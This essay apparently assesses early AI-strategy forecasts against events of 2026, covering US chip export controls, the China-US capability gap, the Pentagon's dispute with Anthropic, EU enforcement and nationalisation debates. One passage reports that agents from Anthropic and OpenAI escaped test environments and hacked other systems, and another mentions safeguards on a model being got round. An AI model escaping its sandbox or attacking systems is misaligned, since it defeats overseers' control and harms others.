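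The US government had restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, but it aimed its export rules of 7 October 2022 specifically at AI. The rules barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most useful for AI, and limited China's access to the machines and software for making such chips. Gaming chips were exempt. The government updated the rules a year later.

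Policy since then has moved "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but it allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

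These rules covered shipments of chips, and Chinese companies found that they could rent chips abroad instead. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

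"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the 20,000-chip cluster above. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that operate as one system. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass chips on, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

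This confirms the mechanism in Branwen's essay, since the controls are only possible because so few companies make advanced chips. But Branwen and Berglas imagined an agreement to withhold faster chips from everybody, and Bostrom thought in 2014 that slower hardware progress would probably be safer. The United States instead withholds chips from its rivals while its own companies buy as many as they can, so the controls may slow China without slowing AI as a whole. Branwen also considered China, but mainly as a country that would refuse to join an agreement.

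### Have the controls slowed China?

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index of general capability since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This lag is equally consistent with US export controls working and with their having no effect, because American companies were already ahead in language models before the controls began in October 2022 and had more money.

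Measurements of the gap as a percentage are harder to interpret. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and also called it a record low. These figures must come from different tests, since the gap did not triple between April and May, so they can't be combined into a trend.

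In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at irregular intervals, so the gap in months depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them. Epoch AI's numbers illustrate the problem. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were on average eight points behind closed ones. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points would be nearly seven months of progress, yet Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. The two can differ if, for example, the closed models had recently improved faster than usual.

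Benchmarks also go out of date, so *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assesses models by what customers can do with them. According to the paper, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but by August 2026 GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. This is good evidence that the controls had not kept China out of the most valuable part of the market by then.

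Forecasts changed quickly during 2026. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Four months later, after the rule on rented chips, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

Chinese developers' own plans are better evidence of the mechanism than the size of the gap is. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) reports that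 Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. Without overseas computing power, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027.

Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has delayed GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. One of the people who described the delay to reporters blamed it partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. That forecast was anonymous, and the rule was only a week old. Because both causes are at work, if Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to chips.

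The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19, and Asian data centres began asking American companies to take the place of their Chinese customers. The drop is small, but one would expect prices to fall if Chinese companies had been renting a lot of chips and were losing access to them.

Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, enough to fill seven clusters of 20,000 chips. Such a wide range counts against the claim that governments can easily measure compute. Chips are simple to count as they leave the factory, but much harder to count after they have passed through several resellers in different countries.

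### How a fixed limit loosens

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to get the same result. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 80,000 chips and three months of training today, and the compute it needs halves every year. A government limits one developer to 10,000 chips, while the leading developer, which faces no limit, starts with 80,000 and doubles its stock every year.

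| Year | Chips needed for the capability | Limited developer's chips | Leader's chips | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 times |
| 1 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 320,000 | 32 times |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 640,000 | 64 times |

The limited developer gets the capability after three years, although by then it is much further behind the leader than it was at the start. The same limit can therefore keep a rival behind without keeping a dangerous capability out of its hands. Which matters more depends on whether the concern is losing a race or what a developer could do with today's best models.

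Tightening the limit adds relatively little delay. If the capability needs R times as much compute as the developer has, the delay is log₂R halving periods, so cutting the developer from 10,000 chips to 5,000 would add only one more year.

A longer training run also shortens the delay. Ten thousand chips do as much work in a year as 40,000 do in three months, so the limited developer could start a one-year training run after the first year and finish at the end of the second. Progress may also be faster than the example assumes. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, three halvings take two years.

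Rules that apply above a fixed amount of compute go out of date in the same way. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ once the compute required had halved three and a third times. A model with the same abilities would then fall far below the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

The example assumes that both developers learn of each improvement at the same time. In practice, researchers need compute to test new ideas, and the company with more compute can run more experiments. If the leader also keeps its discoveries private, the limited developer's compute requirements fall more slowly. Chip controls therefore work better when companies stop publishing their methods, as the leading American companies largely have.

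Scarcity also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to be efficient. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Distillation also saves compute, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from computation already done on someone else's chips. This helps explain why the November rule and American companies' efforts against distillation together worry Chinese developers more than either might alone. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods these companies had long relied on.

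### Chinese chips

A chokepoint lasts only until someone develops an alternative, and export controls give the excluded country a reason to try. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a Chinese-made chip of the 7-nanometre generation, a few years behind the best. Some critics concluded that the controls were speeding up China's efforts to make its own AI chips, and that keeping China dependent on foreign chips would have been wiser. Others replied that China had been pursuing independence since long before the October 2022 controls. Both may be right, since an embargo can lead a government to pursue the same goal with more money and urgency.

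Branwen's essay identified Chinese factories as the main threat to any scheme for controlling chips. It quoted a Chinese chip designer's projection that China would catch up with Intel and other leaders by about 2031, which does not look absurd in 2026. The essay also used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that states can hold back the most advanced form of a technology much more easily than older forms. Countries that developed nuclear weapons late have mostly built crude bombs, and none has quickly matched the best American or Russian designs. Huawei's chip fits this pattern. Manufacturers may be able to make fairly advanced chips without ASML's newest machines, but at a considerable loss of efficiency, which a country can partly offset if it can afford more chips and electricity.

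### Running models after training

Early arguments about hardware mostly concerned whether anyone could build a powerful AI at all, but most AI compute now goes to running existing models. Even before ChatGPT, Google reported that running models took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning, and estimates from Nvidia and Amazon were as high as 90%. Since then, companies have introduced models that reason at length before they answer and agents that work for hours.

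The number of chips a country has limits how many AI workers it can run, which makes chips more valuable to it. If two countries have equally good models and one has eight times as many chips, it can run about eight times as many copies. Moonshot hit this limit in July, when it had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3. A chip embargo can therefore hold back a country's use of AI even after its developers have caught up in model quality. Comparisons between countries' best models don't measure this effect.

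The November rule probably restricts training AI models more than running them. It counts the chips in linked data centres together, but a Chinese company might rent just under the threshold at several unconnected sites. Those sites could run a chatbot, since separate copies can answer separate customers, but they would be little help with a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly.

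Chip controls are weakest against small users. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them can hold one copy of Kimi K3. The roughly 760 chips that the November rule allows could hold about 40 copies. Smaller models run on gaming chips, which the controls have exempted since 2022. A criminal group that wants help with hacking may need only one copy of an open-weight model, and it can rent hardware to run that copy that uses no more electricity than an ordinary office.

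## The prediction that states would become central actors

Export controls on chips show one government treating AI as part of its rivalry with another. Early writers expected governments to go much further, watching the leading AI projects and then restricting them or taking them over.

### The early argument

In 2009, some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat it, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, who later helped build the 2013 race model, considered how regulating AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in ability that might follow once AIs can design better AIs.

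Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then explained why states would want control. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get advanced AI a few months or years before anyone else, and use it to speed up all its other research. If a new generation of weapons normally takes ten years to develop, and AI makes research 50 times as fast, a country with a six-month lead could do 25 years of research and be more than two generations ahead by the time its rival got the same AI. They thought this gap might let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. Governments would therefore have strong reasons to push AI forward and to control any system that could set off an intelligence explosion.

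They thought states had more to gain from arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons, because merely developing advanced AI endangers everyone. But they thought it would be harder to achieve. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large equipment, whereas AI requires only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor researchers and machines throughout a country. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish.

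In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) predicted that the US military would at some point confiscate the AI project from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. He quoted Sam Altman, who thought that governments would probably "out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously.

Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes at length Bostrom's forecast in *Superintelligence* of how states would respond if superintelligence seemed near. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists came to believe that it might be just around the corner, the agencies would probably start watching, and a project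 that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". If leaders also took the danger seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work. *Superintelligence* also considers international control, which might be possible if global institutions were strong enough by then.

*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, first version 2016) offered advice instead of a forecast. It listed qualities that good AI policy should have, and addressed companies, investors and charities as well as states. The revised version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), argued that governments should be able to impose surveillance or suppress dangerous technology if nothing milder would prevent a catastrophe.

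Some of these writers allowed that governments might fail to step in. Tomasik thought a project could stay private if its abilities leapt ahead before anyone realised what was coming, if its developers stayed hidden for long enough, or if they moved to a country that would leave them alone. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a dominant AI firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources unpunished. He too made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. People who expected a seed AI to be built in a basement therefore had the best reason to think that states would play little part.

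### Seven parts of the prediction

The forecast combines several things that governments might do, and only some of them have happened.

| Part | What these writers expected | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Intelligence agencies watch leading projects once scientists think superintelligence is near | Happened |
| Funding | Governments outspend private companies | Has not happened |
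| Military use | A decisive advantage, mainly through faster research | Armed forces use AI, but for more ordinary tasks |
| Export controls | Barely mentioned | Happened |
| Oversight | Regulation or a ban if leaders accept the danger | Mostly voluntary in the US, binding in the EU |
| Takeover | Confiscation or prompt nationalisation | Has not happened |
| Agreements | Very valuable, but hard to verify | Talks, but no binding limits on development |

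### Attention without much money

By 2025, official bodies were using Shulman and Armstrong's comparison. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the company Gladstone AI, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, there were reports in June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

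Governments found the leading projects more easily than Bostrom expected. He thought AI research would be harder to monitor than brain emulation because it needed only a personal computer. But the leading projects need enormous data centres, and their owners advertise them. Altman himself approached American intelligence officials in 2017 to ask for money.

Altman's forecast about funding has been wrong so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says one limit on the AI race is whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of spending over the next five years. He gives the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, as $10 million, less than a leading company might pay one senior researcher. Altman's forecast applied only once governments became serious, so he could answer that they are not serious yet.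 But he would then have to concede that private companies have led for years after governments started paying attention.

The first reader to comment on Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 text asked whether a race between corporations was also worth considering. In the early years of large language models, that race turned out to be more important than the one between states.

### Military use and the dispute with Anthropic

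Shulman and Armstrong did not think drones and other automated weapons would upset the balance between leading powers, because a country slightly behind could still deter attack with older weapons. They expected AI to matter mainly by speeding up the invention of new weapons. So far, the best-known military uses of AI have been closer to automated weapons than to weapons research.

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the main example. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, a system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude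 at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over who decides how the military may use its models. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It wanted assurances that Claude would not control fully autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

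In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard recounts that the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms. The 1950 law gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Instead of using it, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

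The Pentagon used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one of the designations unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful national security threat in the company's products.

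On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national-security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

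The early writers expected governments to want control over AI, and the Pentagon did object to a private company's veto. But it responded by removing Claude from its systems, which is almost the opposite of confiscating it. The government was also inconsistent, since the NSA, which reportedly found Mythos useful, is part of the Defense Department. A state with many agencies can want to punish a developer while depending on it. The early forecasts mostly treated each government as a single actor with one plan.

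### Control over exports and developers

Both leading AI powers now claim some control over which AI technology can be exported. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. The early writers thought much less about export controls than about states racing to build AI or agreeing to limit it.

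The US government also intervened in a release in June 2026, when it had Anthropic temporarily restrict Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business apparently alerted them. Anthropic maintained the problem was limited. The Cairo Review points out that it was unclear who had the authority to decide, and that officials, intelligence agencies and companies seem to have improvised. Bostrom and colleagues had hoped for governments that could act much faster than treaties allow, but they also warned about bad regulation "rushed through in haste". They did not foresee that a cloud company might act as an informal inspector.

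American policy on overseeing AI developers changed quickly during the year. In March the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Ferguson wrote that day that the government had made "a conscious decision not to regulate".

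Less than four months later, on 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, so the title does not mean officials expect superintelligence soon. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

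Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
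- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of them had become law by early December.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so its reach remains uncertain.

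Bostrom imagined governments taking control of AI projects within their reach. Ferguson counts only one real European AI developer, Mistral, and notes that its best model ranked 114th on one list of language models. The EU instead has power over American companies because they want European customers.

Early writers expected governments to oversee AI because it promised decisive power. The restriction on Fable 5 and the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic do stem from security concerns, though neither required anyone to believe in an intelligence explosion. Much other regulation has different causes. Ferguson cites about 370 AI measures in state legislatures this year, and polls in which 76% of Americans want AI regulated and most voters in Republican-leaning states want companies to be liable if AI harms children. These worries would produce laws even if AI had no military value, so the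 early writers deserve only partial credit for predicting oversight.

### Why no government has taken over a leading project

No government has nationalised a leading AI developer, and private companies still decide what to build. But nationalisation has entered official discussion. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

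Partial public ownership has more support. In June, both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were open to it, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a share*). On 1 October, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) described an interview in which Trump was asked about stakes in the two companies and replied, "I might." A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits, but it would give a government little power to direct research.

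The Cairo Review suggests several reasons why Washington would avoid a takeover. The government would have to settle disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution. It can also get much of what it wants more easily, first by demanding information about models, then by attaching conditions to their release, and later by working with the developers to build secret versions. Full nationalisation would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

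*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly predicts that American control will grow through many separate policies until the boundary between regulation and nationalisation blurs. That plausibly describes 2026, but the prediction is almost impossible to refute, because any active government will confirm it if every contract or reporting rule counts as a step towards nationalisation. Tomasik hedged in the same way when he wrote that governments would control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google".

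China already has more power over its companies, so it has less need to own them. It can influence them through data rules, model registration, state purchases and access to computing power. A takeover might also drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who make a developer valuable. This is a general problem with Tomasik's forecast, since a military can seize a developer's offices and model weights much more easily than it can make the staff keep inventing things.

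Carrigan, a sociologist, called Bostrom's expectations politically naive, partly because Bostrom wrote as if technology firms were not already tied to the national security system. Anthropic's Pentagon contract and the use of Claude in classified systems are examples of such ties. These ties may also make seizure by the state less necessary. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company with close ties to the state can still refuse its demands.

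Bostrom's forecast can still hold if its condition for government action has not been met. Gladstone AI wrote in 2025 that American laboratories believed they were about to develop superintelligence, and Anthropic warned in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If such warnings meet the condition, governments have not acted "promptly" as the forecast said they would. If political leaders must also believe the warnings, the forecast remains untested, and cannot be tested until someone can say what a convinced government would do differently.

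### Agreements between states

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to hand that decision to a computer anyway. It mentions one counterexample, the Soviet Perimeter or "Dead Hand" system, which could have launched missiles automatically.

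By May 2026, Mythos had helped put a broader dialogue about AI on the agenda of a US-China summit in Beijing. In September the two countries announced such a dialogue, with a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not describe any. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that none of the written statements included this agreement.

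This is roughly what Shulman and Armstrong would have predicted, since states give up little by holding talks and neither side has accepted inspections. Tomasik had also quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to make. But the early writers may have been too pessimistic about verification, because training a leading model now takes far more visible hardware than they assumed.

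### Does treating AI as a security matter make conflict more likely?

The Cairo Review analysis criticises Anthropic for combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The more dangerous American companies say AI is, the stronger the case for denying it to China. But China then has more reason to treat those companies as part of a US security project, and to see their safety standards as an excuse to exclude it. Both governments may respond by pulling their own developers closer.

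People worried about an AI arms race between governments before large language models existed. A friend warned Tomasik that talking about one might make governments start it sooner. Tomasik also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They generally agreed that the US military would not try to prevent advanced AI, even if it was dangerous, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. American officials used much the same argument in 2025 when they removed safety rules.

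Tomasik still preferred open discussion. He reasoned that films had already made the idea of powerful AI familiar, and that if governments considered the problem decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate before they panicked. The response to Mythos gives this some support, since fear of its hacking abilities helped bring about talks as well as new restrictions. Ferguson compares the present to the years around the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which the superpowers limited nuclear testing and later their arsenals. He wants an equivalent agreement on AI quickly, but his comparison suggests that governments may not reach one until they are badly frightened.

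*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has human-level AI. In that period, states would have to guess what their rivals can do, as the United States did during the missile-gap scare.

The effect probably depends on which security measures a government takes. Protecting model weights from theft deprives China of nothing it was entitled to. Promising to use AI to gain military dominance gives China a reason to race, and cutting off its chips may do the same. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested using America's lead instead to build an international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that might include China.

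State involvement can also make coordination easier, which critics of the security approach can overlook. Tomasik thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. Two governments can sign a treaty without breaking competition law, but in 2026 the leading American companies faced a lawsuit within a week of agreeing in public that AI should slow down.

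## Why these claims survived when other early claims did not

At least part of each of the six early claims has held up, though no government has seized an AI developer. But anyone who searches old papers for successful forecasts will find some, even if the people who made them were usually wrong. Judging how good these researchers were at strategy also requires counting the forgotten claims.

Six claims that held up are better evidence of foresight if early writers on AI macrostrategy made eight claims in total than if they made sixty. If a guess has a one-in-ten chance of coming true, sixty guesses would produce six successes on average, but eight would produce six or more only about once in 43,000 attempts. The difficulty of the claims matters too. If each of the eight had a 50% chance of coming true by luck, six or more would come true about 14% of the time.

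This arithmetic treats the claims as independent, which they are not. Once AI is worth billions of dollars, companies will likely race to build it, spies will likely try to steal it, and governments will likely take an interest. Someone who correctly guessed that AI would become so valuable could get several claims right from that one insight.

### A sample from lists written at the time

A fairer test starts from lists that people made before they could know the results. In his July 2014 talk, Bostrom presented 12 "signposts", which he called very tentative. On his slides, he marked each one "Yes" if he wanted more or faster progress, "No" if he wanted less, and with a question mark if he was unsure. The table below includes only the six that concern AI or another route to superintelligence. The others cover effective altruism, peace, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, economic growth and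 smaller catastrophes.

The other eight claims are the main strategic claims in *Superintelligence*, as described in Brundage's 2015 review and Katja Grace's chapter summaries for an online reading group. A claim has "held up" if its reasoning still fits events, and has "failed" if events went against it or removed a condition it depended on. It has "changed" if the mechanism it describes is visible but its forecast or advice needs serious amendment. It is "undecided" if it depends on something that has not happened or on a comparison nobody can make.

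| Claim | Source | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower hardware progress would be safer | Talk | Undecided | Nobody can observe a world with slower chips |
| Brain emulation should get less funding | Talk | Undecided | AI advanced without it, so its feared side effects remain untested |
| Human cognitive enhancement should come faster | Talk | Failed | It needed decades, and AI moved faster |
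| AI should arrive somewhat later | Talk | Undecided | Some company leaders now agree, but Bostrom has since made a case for speed |
| The leading project should be years ahead | Talk | Changed | Leads last months, so caution depends more on agreements and rules |
| Research on controlling AI should go faster | Talk | Held up | Developers admit that they have not solved the problem |
| AI is the likeliest route to superintelligence | Book | Held up | No other route has come close |
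| Human-level AI would probably become superintelligent within minutes to years | Book | Undecided | AI has begun to speed up AI research, but the outcome is unknown |
| One project could gain a decisive advantage | Book | Undecided | None has, but self-improving AI might still make it possible |
| A small group might build superintelligence | Book | Failed | Leading models need enormous data centres |
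| States would watch leading projects and take them over | Book | Changed | They watch and restrict, but have not taken over |
| Society should speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones | Book | Held up | Finding HAWK's flaw before anyone used it prevented harm |
| Rivalry harms safety, so projects should collaborate | Book | Held up | Companies have cut tests and promises under pressure, with some exceptions |
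| Without great care, superintelligence would be catastrophic | Book | Undecided | Nobody has built one |

Four of the 14 claims have held up, two have changed, two have failed and six are undecided. If the changed claims do not count as successes, the share that eventually holds up could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. That is a respectable record for predictions about a technology that did not yet exist, but it is much less impressive than six out of six. Several verdicts are open to dispute, and changing one or two would noticeably alter the result.

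The ideas that now look prescient did not always stand out to readers. Brundage did not mention espionage in his review. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), a sceptical essay, reduces the book to 14 points, most of them about a rapid intelligence explosion, its catastrophic result and the difficulty of giving a machine good values. Only the last point, a call for a collaborative and cautious approach, is close to any of the six surviving claims.

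This sample also makes early claims look more accurate than a sample from Hanson or Yudkowsky would, because Bostrom often hedged, while Hanson and Yudkowsky each committed to a particular route to advanced AI.

### Brain emulation and better brains

Hanson expected brain emulations to arrive before ordinary AI reached human level. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post about the premise of his book *The Age of Em*, he guessed that emulations would arrive within roughly a century. He cared more about the order than the date, and thought ordinary AI "should take centuries" at past rates of progress. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argued that artificial software would long need "unrealistically large investments" to match the brain at what brains do best.

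The investments did turn out to be enormous, but companies made them. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson still guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. By late 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, while language models were carrying out long software tasks and finding flaws that expert cryptographers had missed. Emulation could now come first only if progress in language models stopped, and there is no sign of that.

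Other experts had judged the prospects of brain emulation better. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups about which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. Among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% included brain emulation. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

Bostrom expected AI to come before emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he said that attempts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", which borrows features of the brain without copying a whole one. *Superintelligence 27* lists possible advantages of emulations, such as inheriting human values. But people might then use emulations to build AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Bostrom said his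 research group had analysed the question at length and still disagreed about it. The disagreement matters little now, because AI has developed without emulation.

In the same article for The Conversation, Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path might be to improve human intelligence first, perhaps by genetic engineering, so that smarter people could do a better job of building AI. But people take a long time to grow up. A child conceived in early 2014 would be 12 at the end of 2026, too young to help.

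### Small teams and sudden jumps

Bostrom thought a small AI project might succeed if most of the necessary ideas were already public and a few people could add what was missing. Nobody can rule this out until someone builds superintelligence. But published ideas did not enable small teams to train leading models, because training also required thousands of chips. Yudkowsky's stronger version, in which someone builds a seed AI in a basement, is clearly wrong about who leads the field.

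A sudden jump in ability is a separate claim, because a large company could produce one too. Bostrom described the speed of improvement with a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow once AI reached human level, at first because investors would notice and later because the AI would do much of the work itself. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, since a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy much more hardware.

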